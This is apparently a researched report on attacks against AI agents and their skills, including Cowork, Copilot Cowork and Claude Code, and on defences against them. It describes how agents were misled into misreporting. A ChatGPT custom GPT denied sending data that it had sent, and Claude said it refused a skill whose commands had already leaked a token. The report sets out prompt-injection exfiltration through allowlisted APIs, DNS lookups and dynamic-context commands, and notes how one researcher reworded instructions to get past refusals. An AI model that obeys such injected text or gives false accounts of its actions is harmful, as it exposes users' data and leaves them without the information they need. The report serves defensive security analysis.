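### What Cowork's virtual machine keeps out

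Most Cowork users are not programmers, so Anthropic could not expect them to judge shell commands in approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company wanted a boundary that did not depend on the user's judgment. The first version of Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on the user's desktop. Code in that machine could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder on the real computer, and the user's stored credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

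The code could also connect only to destinations on a short allowlist. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside analysis of the product, found that Cowork blocks direct network connections and routes traffic through a proxy that checks each destination against the list. The list includes GitHub, services that supply software libraries, and Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access Claude.

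These limits would have made Cherny's ransomware much less damaging. Her skill could not have downloaded anything from an unlisted server, and any malware that did arrive could have encrypted only the connected folders.

### One address, many accounts

An allowlist controls which addresses a program can reach, but not whose account receives the data there. Every Anthropic customer uses the same API address, and the API identifies each customer by a key, a secret string sent with each request. One part of the API stores uploaded files in the key holder's account. If code in the sandbox uploads a victim's file with an attacker's key, the request goes to a permitted address and the file ends up in the attacker's account.

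Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, found this gap in October 2025, before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, examines the tool that runs code in Claude's chat product. The tool's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first entry on its list of allowed domains was Anthropic's API. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude retrieved the user's previous conversation, saved it as a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. An attacker could take up to 30 MB per upload this way and could upload more than one file.

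The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time. Rehberger thought the visible API key was triggering the refusals, and he eventually got past them by making the instructions look more harmless. The refusals slowed the attack, but an attacker could keep revising the document until it worked.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October. The company closed the report an hour later as out of scope and called it a model safety issue. He objected that the default network configuration let private data out, which made it a security vulnerability. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. The route was still open when Cowork launched.

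### The loan estimate in the attacker's account

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* applied Rehberger's method to the new product:

1. The user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, including appraisals and loan estimates.
2. The user uploaded a Word file that looked like a skill for real estate work, the sort of thing someone might share on a forum. It also contained instructions in text too small and faint to notice.
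3. The user asked Cowork to analyze the documents with this "skill".
4. Claude read the file and followed the hidden instructions. It sent the largest available document to Anthropic's API with the attacker's key.
5. A loan estimate appeared in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. It contained financial figures and partial social security numbers.

Cowork never asked for approval. The upload appeared on screen as a running command, and a user who expanded that entry could have read the request. But they would have seen a connection to Anthropic, whose product they were using, and the file might already have been uploaded.

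At launch, Anthropic told users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program, and its demonstration supports them. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* reports that Anthropic also advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files. PromptArmor pointed out that the company was meanwhile encouraging people to let Cowork organize their desktops.

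The main test used Claude Haiku, a smaller model than Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 sent customer records to an attacker's account after a user who was developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor doesn't report the number of attempts for either test, so although we know the stronger model could fall for this kind of attack, we don't know how much harder it was to fool.

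The virtual machine protected everything the user hadn't connected, but it also made the theft harder for an employer to notice. Anthropic acknowledges that a company's endpoint protection can't monitor activity inside the machine, so administrators had to rely on event logs they could retrieve afterward.

### Why it matters that the "skill" was a Word file

PromptArmor's file was a single document with no SKILL.md or scripts, and the user never installed it, so it was not technically a skill. Claude opened it with a skill for reading Word files. PromptArmor says that an ordinary document, a web page or a connected service could have delivered the same instructions. Anthropic's account of the incident refers only to a malicious file.

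The attack therefore extended beyond skills. A company that banned employees from uploading skills, or scanned every skill they installed, could still have lost the loan estimate.

The test is weaker evidence about real skills than PromptArmor's wording suggests. A SKILL.md file is plain text, so an author can't shrink the font or turn it white, and a careful reader is more likely to spot the instruction. A real skill could instead put the upload in a bundled script, which Claude might run without reading. In PromptArmor's test, Claude had to read the hidden instructions and make the request itself, which gave it a chance to refuse.

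The disguise may also have helped because someone who asks Claude to use a document as a skill is asking it to follow the document's instructions, unlike someone who asks for a summary. PromptArmor didn't run the same attack without the disguise, so the disguise's effect is unknown.

### A fix for Cowork, and the same leak in chat

Anthropic published its account of the incident in late May 2026, and Willison (2026) linked to it on 30 May. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now considers each entry a "capability grant", because allowing an address also allows everything a program can do there. Allowing the API's address let programs upload files to any Anthropic account.

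The fix is another proxy, inside the virtual machine, which intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those carrying the session token that Anthropic issued to that machine. It therefore rejects a request with an attacker's key. Anthropic put the check there because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. Rehberger had suggested a similar fix in October 2025, in which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

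Anthropic doesn't say when it made the change, so Cowork users may have been exposed for up to four and a half months after PromptArmor's post. Pluto Security partly confirmed the fix. It found that Cowork decrypts and inspects traffic to Anthropic's API, but it doesn't report testing whether the proxy rejects someone else's key.

The same route worked again that summer in a different product. PromptArmor's *Anthropic’s Skill Scanner Defeated by Backdoored Skills* describes a real, installed skill that sent files from a user's chat to an attacker's Claude account under the default "Package managers only" setting. These tests ran in Claude chats, outside Cowork's virtual machine. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic closed the route in Cowork but left it open in chat, where Rehberger first found it. PromptArmor does not mention a later fix.

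Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide for company security teams last updated in September, reports that Cowork's sandbox has run on Anthropic's servers by default since July, though existing desktop deployments can still run it locally. According to the guide, cloud sessions go through a proxy that the sandbox can't bypass, but it doesn't specify whether the proxy checks whose key a request carries. Anthropic described its fix before the move and only for the local virtual machine, so cloud sessions may or may not have the same protection.

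### Other ways around an allowlist

Checking the key protects only one address. Pluto Security found that Cowork checks the destination of traffic to GitHub and the library services but does not decrypt the contents. Anyone can open a GitHub account, and Mitiga's Cursor skill had already sent a stolen project to an attacker's repository. Rehberger suspected that other addresses on Claude's list would allow similar leaks, but he didn't demonstrate one.

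Other vendors have trusted addresses that outsiders could use. Willison describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman, which allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. An attacker's form could therefore collect the contents of a user's emails. The default allowlist of Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can record incoming requests. The malicious instructions came from an email in the Superhuman case and a web page in the Antigravity case, but a skill could contain the same kind of text.

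Some of an assistant's traffic bypasses the allowlist. Harmonic Security notes that Claude's network setting doesn't apply to web search, web fetching or connected services, including the extension that lets Claude control Chrome. Pluto Security recommends that administrators turn off web search unless an approved task needs it.

Claude's web-fetching tool has its own restriction that stops Claude from inventing an address with private data in it. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had bypassed this restriction by using the tool's ability to follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with links for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following such links.

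An administrator can turn off all network access for the sandbox, and Harmonic Security says this is the default for new Enterprise organizations. That blocks the upload route, but it also stops Claude from downloading the libraries it needs for some tasks. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026) recommends turning off network access for the most cautious companies and "Package managers only" for those that want a balance. The second recommendation is reasonable for Cowork if Anthropic's fix applies to the session, but files leaked under that setting in PromptArmor's later test in chat.

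### Installed skills in Microsoft Copilot Cowork

PromptArmor has also attacked Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's Outlook, Teams and SharePoint data. These tests used real malicious skills. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* explains that the product loads users' own skills from SKILL.md files in their OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, used a skill that ran when the user asked for a review of the week's work. Five of the skill's 81 lines were malicious and presented the theft as a way to add document previews to the review. The agent collected download links that anyone could use and put them in the image addresses of a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, Teams tried to load the images, which sent the links to the attacker's site.

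Microsoft's documentation said that Copilot Cowork asks before sending a message, but it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. The agent's activity log didn't show the malicious content. The attack succeeded in all five trials. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly than the product's automatic choice of models and leaked more documents. A stricter limit on the sandbox's own connections would not have stopped the theft, because the data left when the user opened Teams.

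PromptArmor treated this as a risk in the product's design and published it as a warning to users. Administrators can block downloads from SharePoint, but users then can't print those files or open them in desktop programs such as Word.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a later attack in which the harmful part was a script in a skill for finding inconsistencies between documents. When a user asked the skill to compare a contract with a proposal, it produced a full report, but its script also contacted the attacker, which the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

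The script used a Microsoft service that copies files into and out of the sandbox. The service ran outside the sandbox, had internet access and accepted any web address as the source of a file. The script used the service to fetch the attacker's commands, ran them, and sent the results out in the web address of another request. The attacker could then read the user's email and retrieve files from connected services. Pressing the stop button didn't end the attack, because processes already running in the background continued.

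PromptArmor reported the flaw to Microsoft on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw. Microsoft had a specific software flaw to repair in this case, whereas the Teams attack had relied on features that worked as Microsoft designed them.

### The nearest ChatGPT case

The closest demonstration against ChatGPT used a custom GPT, a version of the assistant that someone set up with their own instructions and files. Like a skill, it lets a stranger's instructions guide the model, but the user opens it as a separate assistant instead of installing a folder. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) presented its custom GPT as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment.

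ChatGPT's sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections but allowed domain name lookups, which turn a site's name into a numerical address. The researchers hid the data in the names being looked up, and the lookups reached a server they controlled. ChatGPT showed no approval prompt. When the user asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, it said it had not. OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem internally and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

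## Can a skill run commands before the model has read it?

In the earlier attacks on Claude Code and Cursor, the model had to do something itself, such as start a script or send a message. Claude Code also lets a skill's author put commands in SKILL.md that run before the model receives the text. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, tested how an attacker could use this feature. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (11 May 2026) describes a skill that sent out a GitHub login token before the model read the skill and said it would not run it.

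### How dynamic context works

Dynamic context saves the model from looking up information that a skill always needs. Anthropic gives the example of a skill that summarizes a pull request. The model needs the changes, the reviewers' comments and the list of changed files. With dynamic context, the skill's author writes the three commands that fetch these into the skill, and Claude Code fills in the results. Otherwise, the model would have to work out and run the commands itself before starting on the summary.

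For a small pull request, the substitution might look like this:

| What the author wrote | What the model receives |
| :- | :- |
| Changed files: (a command that lists them) | Changed files: login.py, test_login.py |
| Comments: (a command that fetches them) | Comments: "Please add a test for empty passwords." |
| Summarize this pull request. | Summarize this pull request. |

The order of events is as follows:

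1. The user types the skill's name, or the model picks the skill because its description fits the request.
2. Claude Code finds the commands in the skill and runs them on the user's machine.
3. It replaces each command with that command's output.
4. The model receives the finished text.

Claude Code here means the ordinary program that surrounds the model. It performs steps 2 and 3 by fixed rules, without input from the model. Anthropic describes this as "preprocessing, not something Claude executes."

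Claude Code scans the file once and inserts the output as plain text, so a command can't print a second command for Claude Code to run. This is a modest safeguard because the first command can already run a whole script.

Dynamic context is Anthropic's addition to the common skill format. It doesn't work in claude.ai chats or through Anthropic's API. The same folder would be dangerous in this way in another vendor's agent only if that agent had a similar feature.

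### Why a refusal comes too late

Refusing can prevent harm only if the harm depends on something the model does. In the PowerPoint test by Schmotz and colleagues, Claude had to start the backup script, and in Cherny's ransomware test it had to start the GIF program, so it could have refused in both cases. With dynamic context, the commands have already finished when the model first reads the skill's instructions. If the model chose the skill itself, it did so based on the name and description.

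The model also receives the output without the command that produced it. If a command uploads a file and then prints "OK", the model sees "OK".

A late warning can still be useful, because a user who learns quickly that a token was stolen can have it revoked and limit the damage. But the model can give that warning only if it realizes that the command ran.

### What Clawsights asked for

Datadog based its experiment on Clawsights, a skill its researchers found in circulation. Clawsights offered Claude Code users a public leaderboard for comparing how much they used the product. The skill was available from a GitHub repository and the skills.sh catalog. The catalog page, skills.sh's *Clawsights* (2026), dates the skill to 10 February and records 10 installs, so few people seem to have found it there.

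A user who ran the original skill would have seen a list of six tasks. The agent would explain that it would get the user's "GitHub identity" to create a profile, and then generate a report on their Claude Code usage. It would show a preview with the user's GitHub name, the number of messages and sessions, and the lines of code changed, along with a warning that the full report would be public. It would then ask, "Ready to upload?", and let the user upload or cancel.

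The preview left out the user's GitHub token, a string that lets a program act on GitHub as that user. The skill's instructions had the agent collect the token in the first step and hide it from the user. The upload then sent it to the Clawsights site with the report. Depending on the token's permissions and the employer's policies, whoever received it might have been able to open private repositories, issues and package registries.

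Datadog calls this a clear attempt to steal credentials, but the text could also have come from a careless developer who wanted to check that people owned the GitHub accounts they claimed. Similarly, Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* that some skills tell agents to put access tokens into web requests, which he calls bad design. Datadog doesn't report what the site did with the tokens it received. Either way, users who agreed to publish some statistics would have given a stranger access to their GitHub accounts.

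### Opus 4.6 refused the original

Datadog first ran Clawsights in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting. The researchers changed the upload address to one they controlled, so that no data would reach the site's operator, and copied everything else word for word.

Opus 4.6 identified the skill as malicious, described how it would take the token and refused to run it. This version had no dynamic context, so the model read the instructions first and would have had to fetch the token and do the upload itself.

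### The altered version sent the token first

The researchers then added an entry to the skill's header that approved all shell commands in advance, and used dynamic context to fetch the token and upload it to their own address.

When the researchers tested this version, Claude Code ran both commands during preprocessing. Opus 4.6 then received the skill and replied, "I'm not going to execute this skill," but the token was already on Datadog's server. The model acknowledged this only after the researchers pointed out that the commands had run.

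The false reassurance could make the theft worse. A developer who reads that Claude has refused a malicious skill will probably delete the skill and go back to work. They would have no obvious reason to revoke their GitHub token, so the attacker could keep using it.

The refusal also gives little evidence that Claude can detect what happens during preprocessing. Datadog describes adding commands to the original skill, which suggests that the old upload instructions were still in the file. Opus 4.6 had already refused those instructions once, and they were probably what it objected to the second time.

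Dynamic context also made the original skill's confirmation question useless. A user who chose "Cancel" in the plain version would have stopped the upload, but the altered version sent the token before the agent could ask.

### What happened with Opus 4.7

In later tests with the newer Opus 4.7, Claude Code ran the skill without recognizing the theft. Datadog saw this consistently across its runs.

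Datadog doesn't make entirely clear which version of the skill it used in these tests. It refers to "the same modified skill" and the same address under its control, but it had modified the skill in two ways. It most likely used the plain version with only the upload address changed, since it presents the result as an example of an attack that doesn't need dynamic context. In that case, Opus 4.7 read and followed the instructions that Opus 4.6 had refused. If Datadog instead used the version with dynamic context, the result shows only that Opus 4.7 failed to notice a theft that had already happened.

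Even if the first interpretation is right, this is weak evidence that the newer model was less safe. Datadog doesn't give the number of runs or say whether Opus 4.7 also used maximum reasoning, and the Opus 4.6 refusal appears to come from a single test. Datadog warns that a model's behavior varies with the prompt, version, tool settings and surrounding context. It says readers should treat the result as an observation about one implementation, not a guarantee about any model version.

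Datadog also doesn't say whether Claude Code stopped to ask "Ready to upload?" in these tests. A user who saw the question could have cancelled, but nothing in the original preview would have shown that their token was at risk.

The dynamic-context result is more robust because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic has released several models since then, but even one more likely to reject malicious skills would receive the skill only after the commands had run.

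### A similar test by Mint Security

Mint Security's *The Invisible Execute* reports much the same outcome with a skill described as summarizing a project's status. Most of its dynamic-context commands were harmless and fetched information such as the date and the latest code change, but one ran a script from the skill's folder. The script sent Mint's server the names of the user's SSH keys (files used to log in to other computers), along with cloud credentials, secrets from the session's environment and the settings for Git, the version-control program. The model received only a one-line message that a connection was OK.

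Claude was more helpful this time. It opened the skill's source files without being asked, recognized the theft and told the user that the script had already run. That warning would have given a real victim a reason to replace the stolen credentials. Mint notes that it didn't try to disguise the script, so the test doesn't show that Claude would usually catch a malicious script.

Mint's second test used a hook defined in the skill's header. The skill claimed to check the health of the developer's setup and asked Claude, among other things, to look for credential files in the project. Each time Claude used a tool, the hook sent the details to Mint's server. The server received five reports, which included the search Claude had written for files likely to hold secrets. Claude told the user that everything was fine. The reports showed Claude's actions, not the contents of the files, but an attacker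 could use them to learn where to look next.

The skill's header had also switched the session to Haiku, a smaller model, which Mint chose because it was less likely to investigate the skill. Haiku's report that it found no problems is therefore weak evidence of how a larger model would have responded. Mint did not report either test to Anthropic as a vulnerability, because both relied on features that work as documented.

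### What the user has to do first

Dynamic context runs only once the skill is on the machine and someone uses it. If the skill came with a copied repository, the developer normally has to accept Claude Code's workspace warning when they first open the folder. Datadog stresses that developers should review the contents at this point. But the warning covers the whole folder, and a developer who wants to work on the code has an obvious reason to accept it.

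Claude Code also loads skills from a second directory when a developer adds one with the add-directory command or launch option. Anthropic describes this as an exception, because the feature is mainly meant to let Claude read and edit more files. flyingpenguin's *AI Loading Unsigned Markdown Is a Context-Trust Defect*, a commentary on a security blog, points out that a developer who adds a stranger's repository for Claude to review also loads that repository's skills.

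Either the user or Claude then has to invoke the skill, and Claude can do so without the user typing its name. In Anthropic's introductory example, Claude chooses a skill that uses dynamic context when the user asks, "What did I change?" An author can turn off this automatic selection, but a malicious author has no reason to.

It is less clear whether the user would normally have to approve the commands. Datadog and Mint both used the allowed-tools field in the skill's header to approve shell commands in advance, and neither reports a run without it. Mint says the user saw no permission prompt. Anthropic's introductory example works without the field, but its command only reads the user's recent code changes, the kind of action Claude Code allows without approval.

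The way Claude Code handles that field may have changed during 2026. In February, Rehberger found that Claude Code generally kept asking for permission even when a skill had set the field. By July, Evans (2026) had found, in *What's the 'Matter' with Skills?* for the security company HiddenLayer, that a skill's own header can widen its permissions. According to Anthropic's August documentation, the field in a project's skill takes effect after the user accepts the workspace warning.

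### Can a reviewer spot the commands?

A person who opens the raw SKILL.md can see dynamic-context commands, even though the model can't. Datadog advises reviewers to look for commands that contact the network or read secrets, and for headers that approve every shell command. It recommends checking nested project folders, plugins and added directories as well as the user's personal skills. Companies can also require a second person to approve any change to a project's Claude Code folder. Datadog warns that searching for suspicious patterns is only a starting point, because an innocent-looking command may start something harmful elsewhere.

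Mint recommends that Claude Code show users a skill's commands before running them. This would have helped with Datadog's skill, where the command itself sent the token away. In Mint's own test, the command in the project-status skill's SKILL.md only ran a script, which contained the code for the theft, so users would have seen only the script's name.

A review also covers only the version that someone read. Claude Code picks up edits to a SKILL.md without restarting the session. A developer could review a project's skills, download a colleague's changes and then run new, unreviewed commands in the same session.

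Text can also be invisible to people but readable to a model. In February 2026, Rehberger added hidden text to a copy of OpenAI's security best practices skill and ran it in Claude Code, with auto-approval on for shell commands. Claude followed the hidden instruction to download and run a script. When he tried again on 10 February, about a week later, Claude Code consistently detected the text and refused. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger left open whether Anthropic had made this change on purpose. Claude.ai had no such protection for skills when he checked.

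### How administrators can turn the feature off

Claude Code has a setting called disableSkillShellExecution that stops dynamic context from running commands. Claude Code Digest (2026) dates the setting's release to 2 April, more than five weeks before Datadog's article. When the setting is on, Claude Code replaces each command with a notice that policy has disabled it, but still loads the rest of the skill.

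The setting applies to skills and custom commands from the user's personal folder, projects, plugins and added directories. It doesn't apply to skills that ship with Claude Code or that a company's administrators deploy. Any user can turn it on, but Anthropic says it is most useful in managed settings, which administrators control and users can't override. If users have to turn it on themselves, it protects only those who already know about the risk.

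flyingpenguin notes that the setting is off by default and argues that it should be on. That seems right for skills that come with someone else's repository. The cost would be fairly small, because Claude could usually still look up the same information with its ordinary tools, under the usual permission checks. It would take longer and use more tokens. A team that relies on dynamic context could have its administrators deploy the skills it trusts, since the setting exempts those.

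The setting would have stopped Datadog's altered skill from sending the token during preprocessing, but it would not have stopped the original Clawsights, which relied on the model to follow written instructions. Anthropic also does not describe the setting as covering hooks, so a company worried about Mint's second test would need a separate control, such as the one Mint points to that allows only hooks defined by administrators.

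The sandbox is a less certain defense. Mint recommends turning it on but warns that it may not cover commands that run during preprocessing, and asks Anthropic to check. Mint doesn't report testing this.

Anthropic has since made the feature somewhat safer. Since 5 October 2026, Claude Code has refused dynamic-context commands that contain certain hidden control characters and shown the user where the characters are. Some companies use hooks to screen what users submit. Before a change on 14 October, a skill's commands might run even if a hook blocked the message that invoked the skill. Claude Code now runs the hook first, so blocking the message also stops the commands. Since 6 November, when the shell sandbox is on, Claude Code has loaded skills from a subfolder of the user's starting folder only if the user moves into that subfolder or starts a session there.

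## What did the user have to do, and do people do it?

In the seven main demonstrations, the researchers also played the part of the victim. The table shows what they did in that role and how much the agent asked them.

| Demonstration | How the material arrived | What the user asked for | Prompts reported | Auto-approval |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Schmotz and colleagues, Claude Code | In the project folder | A change to a slide | One to use the skill, two for Python commands | Yes, after "don't ask again" for Python |
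| Cherny for Cato Networks, Claude | As an altered copy of Anthropic's GIF skill | A GIF | One to trust the skill, perhaps more for Claude's own actions | Not reported |
| PromptArmor, Claude Cowork | As a Word file that the user uploaded as a "skill" | An analysis of property documents | None | Not reported |
| Mitiga, Cursor | The user added the skill to Cursor | Tests for a project | Four interactions, contents not reported | Unclear |
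| Mitiga, Claude Code with Slack | The user installed the skill | Research on a possible acquisition | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rehberger, invisible text, Claude Code | As a copy of an OpenAI skill with hidden text added | Use of the security skill | Not reported | Yes, for shell commands |
| Datadog, Claude Code | As an altered copy of a public skill | Use of the leaderboard skill | None reported before the token left | Yes, set in the skill's header |

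All seven attacks required the user to bring in or trust the attacker's material. Usually the user had to install a skill, but in the Cowork attack the user only uploaded a document, and a project skill can arrive with a copied repository.

The agent's requests to the user afterwards varied much more, from none in Cowork to four interactions in Cursor, and the theft succeeded in both. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well protected a user was. None of the write-ups describes a prompt that would have let the user recognize the harmful step, so even a careful user may have had nothing suspicious to refuse.

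AIR, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported in September 2026 that an attacker could replace a plugin the user already trusted with a malicious one. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini would install the replacement automatically, even when a fingerprint tied the installation to one exact version. AIR told users to update their agents, because no marketplace could fix the flaw. The user doesn't have to click anything during the attack, but must have chosen to trust the original plugin earlier.

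The researchers in the table knew what their skills contained and took each step to complete a test, so their results don't show that a stranger would do the same. Two other experiments tested this on real users by publishing a skill and waiting for people to run it.

### AIR's landing-page skill

AIR ran the larger of the two. Its researchers Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published their report on 22 June 2026. They built a harmless skill called brand-landingpage, which they said took less than an hour to prepare. It offered to interview users about their brand and then build them a landing page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

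The Hacker News describes how the skill got there:

1. AIR asked the maintainer of a popular skill repository on GitHub to add the skill. The repository held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The skill got in after a few days and could then borrow the repository's reputation.
2. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
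3. People installed it and put it to work. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software kit by following documentation on a website, which AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's real documentation.
4. Once enough people had the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script.
5. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. AIR counted the agents it had reached by these messages.

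Cherny's ransomware test had also kept the payload outside the skill, but AIR's skill didn't contain code to download it, only a link to documentation. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. AIR had set out to get both a clean scan and a high star count, which people still treat as proof of safety, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

Users only had to find the skill through an ad or in the repository, install it and ask for a landing page. They may also have had to approve the download, but The Hacker News doesn't report which agents they used or what prompts appeared. This matters because thousands of people approving a prompt would be strong evidence about how people treat prompts, but if their agents were running with auto-approval, the experiment shows only that people will install an advertised skill.

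The people whose addresses AIR collected thought they were installing a design tool and, as far as anyone reports, had not agreed to take part in a test. This helped AIR's test, because the users had no reason to be more careful than usual.

### What Hoppe could confirm

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares AIR's report with what the experiment left on GitHub: the request to add the skill, the review of that request, and the skill itself. Johannes Hoppe, who writes for the training and consulting business Agentic.Schule, found the skill file still available in the repository on 23 September, three months after AIR's report.

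The file contained no malicious code. Its setup instructions for the agent were to treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install the kit if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write similar instructions for a new and changing tool. The only thing wrong was the linked address, which contained the product's name but did not belong to Google.

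A search for Stitch would have turned up Google's own site, so Hoppe slightly overstates the difficulty in saying that someone who didn't know the real address by heart had no chance of noticing. But a marketer who wanted a landing page had no obvious reason to search. At least one automated audit also missed the problem. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated 23 April, covers a skill of the same name that linked to the same site. It wrongly identified the site as the vendor's own and rated the skill safe. It isn't clear whether AIR published that copy.

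There is also some public evidence that the skill spread. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows a first-seen date of 2 May and 39,900 installs. This higher count makes AIR's figure of 26,000 seem less surprising but doesn't confirm it, because one person can install a skill several times, researchers can install it to study it, and some people may never run it. Some installs may also date from after AIR's report, when the skill had become well known.

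The catalog also reproduces part of the skill's text, which describes the user as someone who "understands APIs, environment variables, and HTML," though most of the people AIR advertised it to don't. A marketer who opened the file would have noticed on the first screen that it was written for someone else, but nothing there would have suggested an attack.

The remaining claims rest on AIR's word: the 26,000 agents, the corporate accounts, and its statement that it could have taken full control of every agent it reached. The replacement of the documentation page probably does too, because files on GitHub can't show what another website displayed in May or June. The Hacker News advises readers to be skeptical of the figures because AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace and promoted it at the end of the report. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*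 (Townsend, 2026) reports that AIR later announced its funding and a firewall that checks skills and plugins. AIR therefore had a clear commercial interest in reporting a large number. The method is much better supported than the scale, because anyone can read the skill and see that it sends the agent to an outside page for instructions.

### "What Would Elon Do?"

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, had run a smaller experiment in January 2026 using ClawdHub, a marketplace of skills for Clawdbot, an assistant agent soon renamed Moltbot. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly compares ClawdHub, where people download instructions that others have already worked out, to a mobile app store.

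O'Reilly's skill, "What Would Elon Do?", promised to turn any idea into a business plan, with a strategy, a product specification and a list of tasks for the first week. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs attack techniques, later described the test in a case study, *Supply chain compromise via poisoned ClawdBot Skill*. According to the case study, O'Reilly set up a web server that logged requests, under a domain name that resembled the marketplace's. He then put a prompt injection in one of the skill's supporting files. When someone used the skill, the agent read that file, and the injected text was meant to make Claude Code run a command that contacted his server.

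O'Reilly also made the skill look popular. He told The Stack, in *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, that he had used "a trivial API vulnerability" to push its download count above 4,000. ClawdHub didn't limit how fast someone could send download requests or check whether the requests came from the same person. The false count made the skill the most downloaded on the site.

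Lier reports in *The #1 Downloaded ClawdBot Skill Was a Backdoor* that 16 developers in seven countries ran the skill within eight hours. Lier is a Clawdbot user who read about the experiment, so the figure is second-hand. According to the skill's current text, copied in Playbooks' *What Would Elon Do?*, the original sent only an anonymous signal for counting runs and collected no user data. If so, 16 is probably the number of different internet addresses in O'Reilly's log.

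Some of these people probably had to approve the command. Anyone running the skill in Manual mode, the default at the time, should have seen a prompt showing the command, and would appear in O'Reilly's log only if they approved it. The command included a domain name much like that of the site they had just downloaded the skill from, which may have reassured users who read the prompt. Users in bypass mode, or with a broad enough permission already saved, would have seen no prompt.

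Only sixteen people are reported to have run the skill, but O'Reilly didn't pay or recruit them, and they found it by themselves within a working day. The experiment also gives a rough idea of how misleading a download count can be, since the marketplace displayed at least 250 downloads for each of them. ClawHub's *Wed*, the listing of a copy that the marketplace has since flagged as suspicious, shows 14.9k next to "1 current" and "2 all-time". These are probably downloads and installs, in which case the gap there is even wider.

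TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found one family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. Attackers had cloned useful skills and later added code to steal credentials. The number of victims is unknown, but O'Reilly's experiment suggests it could be far lower than the number of downloads.

Both experiments show that some people will install and run a stranger's skill, but not what proportion would. AIR's script and O'Reilly's server recorded only the people who went ahead, not those who read the skill and closed the page or saw a prompt and refused.

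### How often users approve what the agent asks

There is better data on the later step, when the agent asks to run a command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93 percent. Users may have become more careless, or the agent may have asked for fewer things they didn't want.

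Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber goes further and argues that the person in the loop is not working as a meaningful safeguard.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. The August post includes these figures:

| Habit | Share |
| :- | :- |
| Had written a rule allowing some shell commands, as of June 2026 | 49.5% of active command-line users |
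| Had a rule allowing everything run through a language such as Python | 43% of active command-line users |
| Had a rule allowing any shell command | 5% of active command-line users |
| Had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

The 43 percent figure is the most relevant to malicious skills because a saved permission of this kind allowed the PowerPoint upload. The share with some rule for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week.

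The 62 percent figure is easier to misread because it includes anyone who ever chose "don't ask again" for one narrow command, and that choice wouldn't help most malicious skills. The 25 percent of sessions that started in bypass mode had almost no permission prompts.

In Auto mode, Claude Code suspends permission rules broad enough to let a program do anything, including a general permission for Python. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode, such as Manual.

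### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even a user who read every prompt carefully would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate alone is therefore not evidence that people approve dangerous commands.

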